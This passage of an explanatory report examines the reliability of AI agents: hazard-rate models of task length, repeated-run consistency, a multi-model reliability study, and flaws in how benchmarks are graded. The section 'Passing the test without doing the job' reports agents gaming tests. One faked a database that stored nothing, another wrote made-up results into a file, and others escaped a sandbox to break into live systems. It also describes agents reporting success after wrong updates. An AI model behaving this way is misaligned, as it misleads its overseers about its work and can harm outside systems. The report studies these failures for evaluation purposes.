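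Within two weeks, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. An extra parameter always improves a curve's fit, but he was convinced because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. He put the typical value for agents at about 0.6 and noted that it had changed little over the years. Newer models had improved through a longer λ.

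For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more failures on short tasks than a constant hazard would, even though an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. The table applies the three hazard shapes to a 50% horizon of five hours.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
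| 80% horizon | 1 h 37 min | 45 min | 14 min |
| 90% horizon | 46 min | 13 min | 2 min |
| 99% horizon | 4 min | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Ord's first model predicts that this agent would succeed 99% of the time on four-minute tasks, but the second predicts that rate only for 16-second tasks. The last figure for people, a fifth of a second, is absurd because few tasks worth timing are that short. Figures at the far end of such a curve come from the formula, not from measurements.

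METR's curve gives yet another answer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

so a five-hour agent with β equal to 1 has a 99% horizon of about three minutes. The data do not favour one curve over the other. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted another seven better. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as METR's curve implies, and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. Even the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one, as METR acknowledges in *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

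The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. As software tasks got longer, the average share of the work that agents completed fell from 90% to 44%. In document processing, it fell only from 74% to 71%. Khanal, Tao and Zhou point out that the number of actions an agent needs can be very different from what you would expect from the time a person takes.

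### Hard tasks or bad luck

The half-life and Weibull models both treat failure as an event that occurs during a task. But an agent may also fail because the task is beyond its ability. That would explain why GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, about 97% of these tasks would have had mixed results over six runs.

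If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, differences between tasks would account for two-thirds of the variation in its results, and luck for one-third. More attempts, or a vote among several copies, can help with bad luck but not with the third of tasks on which GPT-5 always fails, unless the cause is a few hard steps of the kind that LEAD can get past.

This mixture can also make the hazard appear to fall. If half of an agent's tasks are safe and the other half carry a constant 1% risk of failure per step, the agent completes 68% of 100-step tasks and 57% of 200-step tasks. The first hundred steps seem to eliminate 32% of runs, and the second hundred only 17% of those left. The risk within each task is constant, but the risky tasks tend to fail early, so a larger share of the remaining runs are on safe tasks.

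Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao later worked out how far it extends. If a model's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. By METR's published figures, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all meet this condition. In Zhao's fit to an older release of the data, o3 and GPT-5 narrowly miss it, and the same statistical model then allows only a rising hazard. A Weibull shape of 0.6 therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

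Repeated runs contain more information. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, and a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Two runs of a one-hour task then involve the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the one long run does. In general, if the hazard within tasks has shape k,

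chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds.

If two runs both succeed more often than one run of twice the length does, k is greater than 1 and the hazard rises. A rough check for GPT-5 points to a rising hazard. With the split into thirds, two runs near its horizon both succeed about 42% of the time, while METR's curve puts its success rate on tasks twice as long at about 36%.

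In Zhao's full analysis, the hazard also appears to rise during a run for many of the strongest models, which contradicts Hamilton's reading of the data. In METR's newer release, nine of the ten leading models had a shape clearly above 1. But when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten did. The result also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, and the experiment with chains of calculations showed that this can be false. If long tasks are harder from the first step, success will fall steeply with length even if the hazard never rises during a run.

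Differences in difficulty also affect the headline horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argued that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Moss's model distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. Random tasks have a lower average success rate because the unusually hard ones pull it down more than the easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was around 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR replied that its method comes closer to measuring random tasks, since the fit includes every task at each length. An operator who can't choose which requests arrive should also care about random tasks, but Moss's and METR's estimates of that horizon differ by a factor of eight for this model.

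### What would settle the question

METR repeats its runs, so hard tasks can be separated from bad luck. To learn how the hazard changes during a run, a tester would also need to record whether the run is still correct at fixed points. If the hazard is constant, the chance of reaching step 48 without an error is the square of the chance of reaching step 24. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, Zhao found that the chance of getting all 48 steps right was, on average, about 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding gap at 96 steps was 13 points. Errors therefore became more likely as runs went on, at least for some of the problems. But the task was simple arithmetic without tools, and nobody has published the same comparison for METR's agents.

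Testers could also run a short and a long version of the same task with identical first steps, as Zhao did, to see whether those steps are harder in the long version. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to choose between the curves at very high success rates.

None of these measurements gives the share of errors that an agent catches in time, which may be the most useful number for the airline. The airline could measure it by adapting the injected-error experiment to its own software. Testers would plant a mistake, such as the wrong fare class in the agent's notes, partway through a practice conversation and count how often the agent notices it before changing the booking.

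## Whether reliability has kept pace with success rates

The airline could use a test with planted mistakes to assess its current agent, but finding out whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable requires comparing several generations of models. Rabanser and colleagues did this with their twelve metrics and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

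### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model worked on two benchmarks, with one scaffold per benchmark. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions with short factual answers, which the agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The second was τ-bench's mock airline, where Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 of 50 tasks that had no known errors.

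Agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions, then again in the three robustness tests, with reworded requests, injected faults or altered data formats.

The June 2026 paper and the project's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, are the sources to use for results. An early preprint reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but it used the faulty formula. The revision also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that held the answer alongside the question and copies of the benchmark on the web.

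### Results by dimension

Outcome consistency on GAIA now ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. GPT-5.5 scores 0.60. After allowing for the upward bias of a score from five runs, this means two of its runs disagree on about a quarter of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly but ties for the highest consistency, at 0.84, because it fails the same questions nearly every time.

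Agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary their order. Averaged over both benchmarks, scores for the mix of actions range from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for order from 0.58 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a weakness in planning. Some of the gap follows from the definitions, though, because two runs with different mixes of actions can't have the same sequence. With these formulas, the mix score can never be lower than the order score.

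In the fault test, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. That test is mild, though, because most faults disappear on a retry. Rewording the request had a larger effect, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96, and several models were affected much more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to the same few valid tool calls, while a reworded research question can lead the agent to run a different series of searches.

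Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved steadily. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, calibration rose from 0.73 to 0.89 on the airline tasks and from 0.81 to 0.88 on GAIA. Discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the airline tasks but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA, with 79% of answers correct, had the lowest discrimination of all 15 agents, at 0.57. Guessing would score 0.5, so having staff check that agent's least confident answers would catch few more errors than having them check answers at random.

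Agents also break fewer rules than they used to. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's airline violations have an average severity weight of 0.6, between medium and high.

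### Why larger models were often less consistent

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they take different approaches on different runs, some of which fail. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of scores.

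The way outcome consistency is measured may offer another explanation. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and so is one that completes every task, but an agent between these extremes will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task. If an agent's chance of success were equal on every task, an improvement from 13% to 50% would lower its outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0. Some small models may therefore look consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks.

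An operator cares more about whether the agent can repeat a success. If two runs disagree on a share d of the tasks, then

chance that both runs succeed = accuracy − d/2.

d can be calculated from outcome consistency once the bias from having few runs is removed. The table shows the results for three models, using GAIA scores from Princeton University's *Benchmark* and airline scores from the dashboard's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2 is the version without extra reasoning.

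| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| GAIA accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA, both of two runs succeed | about 8% | about 20% | about 50% |
| Airline accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Airline outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Airline, both of two runs succeed | 12% | 53% | 73% |

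Outcome consistency on GAIA hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but the chance of two correct answers in a row rose from about 20% to about 50%. After one correct answer, GPT-5.5 has a roughly 80% chance of repeating it, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 is much more dependable for anyone who needs the right answer every time, but outcome consistency alone does not show this improvement.

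### How well the evidence supports a lag

The claim that reliability lags rests mainly on the overall score R, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.92 for R but only 0.43 for outcome consistency.

R follows accuracy so closely partly because a third of it, the predictability component, is the Brier score. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its success rate, and most older agents were badly overconfident on the airline tasks. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, R on those tasks rose from 0.70 to 0.89. Most of that gain came from predictability, the component most closely tied to accuracy, which rose by 0.46, while consistency rose by 0.10 and robustness fell by 0.01.

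R also started close to its ceiling. Claude 3 Haiku completed only a fifth of the airline tasks but scored 0.98 for robustness, so robustness, which makes up a third of R, had almost no room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much the shortfall from a perfect score shrank on each measure. On the airline tasks, the failure rate fell by a factor of 3.9 between these two models, and the gap between R and 1 fell by a factor of 2.6. On GAIA the factors were 2.3 and 1.5. By this measure, reliability still improved less than the success rate, but it did clearly improve.

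Princeton University reports moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where it found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's reliability score (R) on GAIA is 0.79, above the 0.72 of GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning, so the comparison is presumably with the reasoning version. The results may differ because τ-bench's airline tasks use a fixed set of tools and rules, while GAIA tasks involve the open web. Two benchmarks are too few to show which result is typical of other work.

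The airline results also come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. The paper describes five runs per task, but the dashboard's airline figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. That is a difference of only two tasks over two years, too small to show whether outcome consistency improved quickly or slowly.

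Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can greatly change an agent's score. CORE-Bench, for example, asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% on the hard version with the general scaffold used for GAIA and 42% with one made for CORE-Bench, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With Claude Code it scored 78%, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The same group now considers CORE-Bench solved, according to Princeton University's *HAL*. A different scaffold might change consistency just as much, and Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

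### What the success-rate view can reply

Some evidence supports the view that higher success rates bring reliability, since R rises with accuracy and newer agents repeat their successes more often. Reliability can also improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. In their plain-language summary, Rabanser and colleagues calculate that a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years.

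They don't believe that projection, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. But if each tenfold cut takes the same effort, steady effort makes failures fall exponentially, so the disagreement is about how fast they fall.

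The airline results don't establish how fast the failure rate is falling. It would take a little over eight years to fall from 20.5% to 0.1% at the average pace between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, but about three years at the pace between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

The finding about discrimination is harder to reconcile with the success-rate view. R largely rises automatically with accuracy, but discrimination doesn't, and the GAIA results cover far more tasks than the airline ones. GPT-5.5 answers nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2 but is slightly worse at identifying which of its answers are wrong. Until success rates are extremely high, an operator needs that information to decide which work to check.

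### Newer models on easy questions

The models in the Princeton study are now at least six months old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer, on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate its chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each, a total of 16 correct answers.

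The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups. If GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 right for 70% of the groups. It did so for 92.4% because, like agent A, it tends to miss the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions with mixed results.

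Two pairs of successive releases show how single-try accuracy and consistency changed together.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all four tries at a question | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, errors on a single try fell by about a third, while failures to get all 16 tries right fell by more than half. For the Claude models, both fell by about half. Measured this way, reliability improved at least as much as accuracy, which supports the success-rate view.

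The result depends on how long the models reason, and the table uses the highest reasoning settings. On the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right for 74.3% of groups, compared with 80.9% for the older GPT-6 Astra, although the uncertainty in both figures could explain the difference. An operator who chooses a cheaper setting may lose more reliability than they would gain from a new release. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, fell from 80.5% on high to 63.1% on low.

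Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so the failure rates don't describe everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little for an airline agent that works with text. People were right 91% of the time, below the best models, but they were given only one question from each group and one attempt each, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right.

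Most importantly, the exam tests answers, not actions. The models had no tools and nothing to change, so the results don't cover side effects, recovery from mistakes or long chains of dependent steps. The twenty-run test on business tasks showed that the gap was still wide in 2026 on work that does involve these. GPT-6 Astra also ranked higher by pass^20 than by success rate in that test, which suggests that a newer agent's consistency doesn't simply follow from its average score.

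### A comparison at equal success rates

If the success-rate view is right, an operator should be able to infer nearly everything about an agent's reliability from its success rate. Researchers could test this by running several generations of agents on the same few hundred tasks, with at least twenty runs of each task and more than one scaffold. They would then compare older and newer agents at the same success rate, say 95%, by selecting easier tasks for the older agents.

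Separate reliability metrics would add little if agents matched in this way also had similar pass^20 values, discrimination and rates of harmful changes. If these differed widely, buyers would need the metrics. The most useful results would come from agents with success rates above 99%, because the differences should stop mattering there if the success-rate view is right. If the few remaining failures still did serious harm, and the agents' confidence still did not help predict them, higher success rates would not have solved the operator's problem. Kelly and colleagues propose extending their exam to agents that use tools, which would be a start, but they would also have to record what each agent changed.

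## What agent benchmarks score and how far to trust them

Most agent benchmarks check one thing at the end of a run, such as a short answer, a set of software tests or the contents of a database. Few record everything the agent changed. The same run can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a buyer comparing scores needs to know what each benchmark checks.

### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What the grader checks | Do unrequested changes count? |
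|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixes a reported problem in a real software project | Tests of the changed code | No |
| Terminal-Bench | Does technical jobs from a command line | Tests of the resulting system | Only if a test covers them |
| WebArena | Runs errands on copies of websites | The answer or the state of the site | No |
| OSWorld | Works in ordinary desktop programs | Files and settings at the end | No |
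| GAIA | Finds a short fact on the web or in files | The answer | No |
| τ-bench | Serves a customer under a written policy | The database at the end | Partly |
| Vending-Bench | Runs a simulated vending-machine business | Money at the end | Only if they cost money |
| GDPval | Produces a professional's document, spreadsheet or slides | Experts compare it with a person's work | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Completes a freelance project | People judge whether a client would accept it | No |

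The last column follows *One Success Isn't Reliability* for SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and τ-bench.

Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a public project's code and a report of a problem in it. The grader then runs unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the code. People vetted these tests by hand for SWE-bench Verified. The runs are long. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) counted a median of 35 events per run in its sample and a maximum of 250. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found an average of about 120 steps in 86 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a successor. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical work. Its makers put an average of three hours of human review into each task of the second version, according to *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

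The graders in WebArena and OSWorld don't compare the whole environment before and after a run, so an agent that cancels the wrong order on its way to the right page can still pass. They could make this comparison, because the agent's clicks change the websites in WebArena and the desktop in OSWorld. AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, already checks for changes the task didn't call for.

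GAIA grades only the agent's short final answer. The top score in the Princeton study among models released up to May 2026 was 79%.

Customer-service runs are shorter. *From Anomalies to Failures* gives a median of 14 events on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer can also act on the shared system. *TRAJDEBUG* gives an average of 29, but it may count steps differently. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a completion rate of 79.5% on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

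Vending-Bench tests agents over long runs of more than 20 million tokens. Its score is a sum of money, so it is one of the few benchmarks where waste, such as buying stock nobody wants, lowers the score. But deceiving a supplier doesn't lower the score unless the simulation includes a financial penalty for it.

Two benchmarks use paid professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, and the professionals who designed its tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. One task is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000. Manus,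 the best agent when the index launched in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard (Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*).

The choice of jobs strongly affects such scores. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark for frontier models should cover the fields where those models will earn the most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leave out real estate and government. The best model scored 12% on that selection in early November 2026. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the 206 tasks used in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The airline would learn little about refunds from either selection.

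Apart from τ-bench's pass^k, most of these scores come from one run per task or an average over a few, so they don't show how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. Most scores also leave out cost, although the cost of the same task varies with the scaffold and the number of tokens. Lassiter and Bent give this as one reason Princeton researchers built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks in a common system and tracks their cost. Chen and colleagues note that leaderboard positions change within months, so a vendor's undated "best score" may belong to a model that others have since overtaken.

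### Grading the answer, the result or the route

A grader can look at the agent's final answer, at the final state of the environment, or at the trajectory.

The final answer is the easiest thing to check, but a program can still score it wrongly. If the right answer is a fare of $240, a program that requires an exact match will fail an agent that gives the correct fare in a full sentence. A program that only searches for "240" will pass an agent that lists every fare on the page, or one that says the fare is not $240. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that flaws of this kind inflated WebArena scores by 5.2%. A language model can judge the answer instead, but then somebody has to test how often its verdicts match people's and how often they stay the same when it judges the same answer again.

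When an agent acts on its environment, the state of that environment is usually better evidence of success than what the agent says in its answer. A state check accepts any route to the right result, which suits agents because they rarely take the same route twice. Zhu and colleagues list three conditions for it to work. The expected result has to include every acceptable outcome. The check has to cover the parts of the environment that should stay the same as well as those that should change. The right result has to be complicated enough that an agent can't reach it by luck.

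τ-bench broke the last condition. Some of its customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right result is then an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tried an "agent" that returned an empty reply to every request. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 out of 50, while a real agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The real agent had looked up bookings and applied fare rules, and sometimes got them wrong. The empty replies were useless to every customer but never damaged a booking.

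A state check also misses whatever leaves no mark on the state, such as a skipped request for consent, which only the trajectory shows.

Trajectories also show how bad a failure was. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an automated reading of τ-bench airline logs and found a run in which the agent refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. In another run, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A check of the final database would record both simply as failures.

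But requiring one particular route is a mistake. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, change the booking, update the support ticket. The test would fail an agent that looked at the ticket first, skipped the profile or retried a failed lookup, even if the agent did the job correctly.

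Chen and colleagues nevertheless find that researchers are moving towards scoring trajectories, the sequences of steps agents take. Researchers learn less from a single pass or fail as tasks get longer, because a run of several hundred steps can fail in many places. The survey also describes a new risk. Developers now train agents on step-by-step signals of progress. If testers grade with similar signals, both may rely on the same mistaken idea of progress, and the agent would then score well because it had learned that mistake.

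The three methods can work together. The airline could compare the database with the expected result, search the trajectory for a few required actions such as the identity check, and ask a judge only narrow questions about what the agent told the customer. Microsoft's ThinkingBox works in a similar way.

### ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox is the test environment for the 507 business tasks that each model attempted twenty times. In Microsoft's example, a hotel guest requests a quiet room. The agent asks for the booking reference, checks the reservation and says it has added the request. The conversation looks successful, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

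To catch this, ThinkingBox starts every run from the same records and gives it a separate copy of the tools, so nothing left over from one attempt can affect the next. A language model plays the guest and reveals the booking reference and the room preference only if the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the expected ones. Each check c gives 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the verdict is their product:

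V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ.

One failed check therefore fails the whole run. In the quiet-room task, one check compares a digital fingerprint of the final database with the fingerprint of the correct one, so a single extra change fails the run. A second check uses a language model to judge whether the agent said that the room was subject to availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have checks on the final message. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the software reports server breakdowns during a run separately and doesn't count them as the agent's failures.

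An agent might record the guest's preference correctly but in different words. Unless the software standardises the text, the fingerprints will differ and the run will unfairly fail. That would violate the first of Zhu and colleagues' conditions, that the expected result should include every acceptable outcome. To address this problem, Microsoft ran the tasks and removed those with ambiguous goals or results that a program could not verify.

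Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, at 66.5%, and GPT-5.4 was just behind at 65.4%. The paper treats the two as tied, but Opus 5 passed all twenty attempts on 241 tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on only 128.

The researchers put each failed run into one category, based on its messages and tool calls. In about 80% of failures, on average across 14 models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed search, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. In about 10%, the tool accepted the agent's change but the resulting records were wrong. For example, the agent updated the wrong customer's record and then reported success. A check of tool calls would miss these failures because every call looks correct. Multiplying their share of failures by each model's failure rate gives their frequency among all runs.

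| Model | Failed runs | Wrong update, as a share of failures | Wrong update, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

Given 500 similar requests a day, Opus 5 would make about three wrong updates and GPT-5.4 about fourteen, although their success rates are almost the same. These figures are probably underestimates, because a run with both a tool error and a wrong update is counted in only one category. Still, the newest models in the table make wrong updates far less often than o3-pro, a model from 2025.

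The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks and 8% of the car-insurance ones, so a retail benchmark would have been a poor guide for an insurer.

ThinkingBox's simulated customer sometimes invents things. The researchers had two language models check 19,390 of the customer's messages for this, and two people then reviewed 120 of them. The reviewers mostly agreed with the models about messages judged faithful to the script, but much less often about those flagged as invented, so the true rate of invention is uncertain. The published scores have also changed. Microsoft's original post gave Opus 4.6 an average of 37.9%, while the later paper gives it 32.1%, both from twenty runs per task. A buyer who compared one model's old score with another's new one could easily misjudge a five-point gap.

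### Errors in the tasks

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton study kept only the other 26. *ReIn* (2026), which reuses τ-bench to study how agents recover from misunderstandings, also had to filter out faulty annotations first. If the errors made all 24 airline tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 52%. If they made the tasks too easy, a poor agent would gain up to 48 points. Real errors are a mixture of both kinds, so nobody can correct an old score without rechecking the individual tasks.

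τ-bench is not unusual. Zhu and colleagues turned their experience of such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. They asked whether a pass means that the agent did the task, and whether an agent can do the task only if it has the ability that the makers wanted to measure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws on the first point, seven had flaws on the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

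Some of the flaws were severe. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs were too limited. It also left the right answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. On SWE-bench Verified, earlier researchers had found that agents passed the tests with wrong patches on 5.2% of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong, because the leading agents' scores are so close together.

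Experts also make such mistakes. *every benchmark is broken* describes a programming benchmark by olympiad medallists whose public version contained the wrong test cases, so some incorrect solutions passed. The problem has persisted since 2025. In one batch of the benchmark reviews it began publishing in October 2026, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information had been released (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

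These errors matter most for the agents that an operator would trust to work alone. Suppose a benchmark wrongly fails every agent on 5% of its tasks. An agent that actually completes 50% of tasks scores 47.5%, which is close enough. An agent that completes 99% scores about 94%, and five out of six of its recorded failures are caused by the benchmark's errors. An agent that fails twice as often, completing 98%, scores about 93%, so the two scores differ by only about one point. Tests can also pass bad work. If they do so on a few tasks in a hundred, no score can show that an agent fails less than once in a hundred.

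### Passing the test without doing the job

Any agent may run into the faults above by accident, but an agent can also find a fault and exploit it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-authors saw this when they asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each requested value instead of looking it up.

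*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to distinguish two faults. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that a database must store the values customers give it, because it seemed too obvious. The *model gap* is the difference between test conditions and real use, where values are arbitrary. Fixing one gap doesn't fix the other. Unpredictable test data would have caught this trick, but the requirement to store data would still be missing, and another trick might exploit that.

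Stronger checking does not help with either gap. Krentsel and colleagues describe a third, the *evaluation gap*, which arises when the tests don't cover every case in the written requirements. A formal proof can close that gap completely, but it shows only that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions, and the requirements and assumptions may both be wrong. A second agent that reviews the work from the same incomplete requirements is likely to miss the same things.

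Other shortcuts are cruder. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents searched online for a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 ran a script, got errors, and edited the file to contain made-up results. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra had discovered a way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The most serious case Krentsel and colleagues cite is from July 2026, when agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into live systems to try to cheat.

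People cut corners too, but Krentsel and colleagues give two reasons why agents make the problem worse. An agent can try many versions against the same tests in the time a person needs for one, so it is more likely to find a fault in them. It also lacks the background knowledge an experienced employee would use to recognize that a database without data is absurd. If they are right, a fixed benchmark becomes less trustworthy as agents become more capable.

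Testers can make shortcuts harder to find. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recommends hiding some test cases from the agent while it works, so that it can't fit its solution to all of them. Lorica also recommends messier tests, with vague instructions and missing information, and compares the usual practice to testing a medical device on trained nurses when patients will use it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that no test before release can show that the gaps are closed. They want developers to keep monitoring the system in use and to revise the requirements and tests whenever people reject what it did. For example, an airline may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until its agent has paid one.

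### Whether scores carry over to work

Even a correct test that no agent has cheated on may leave out much of what makes work acceptable. In 2025, METR graded the same work both *algorithmically*, by running automated tests, and *holistically*, by having a person decide whether the work as a whole was good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. But none of the passing work that METR's reviewers examined was ready to merge into the project without changes. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

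That sample was small, and the model is now old. Epoch AI has run a broader test of current models on its own work. The test grew out of an attempt by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, to hand over parts of a single job to AI (Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*). In the October 2026 version, six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without help.

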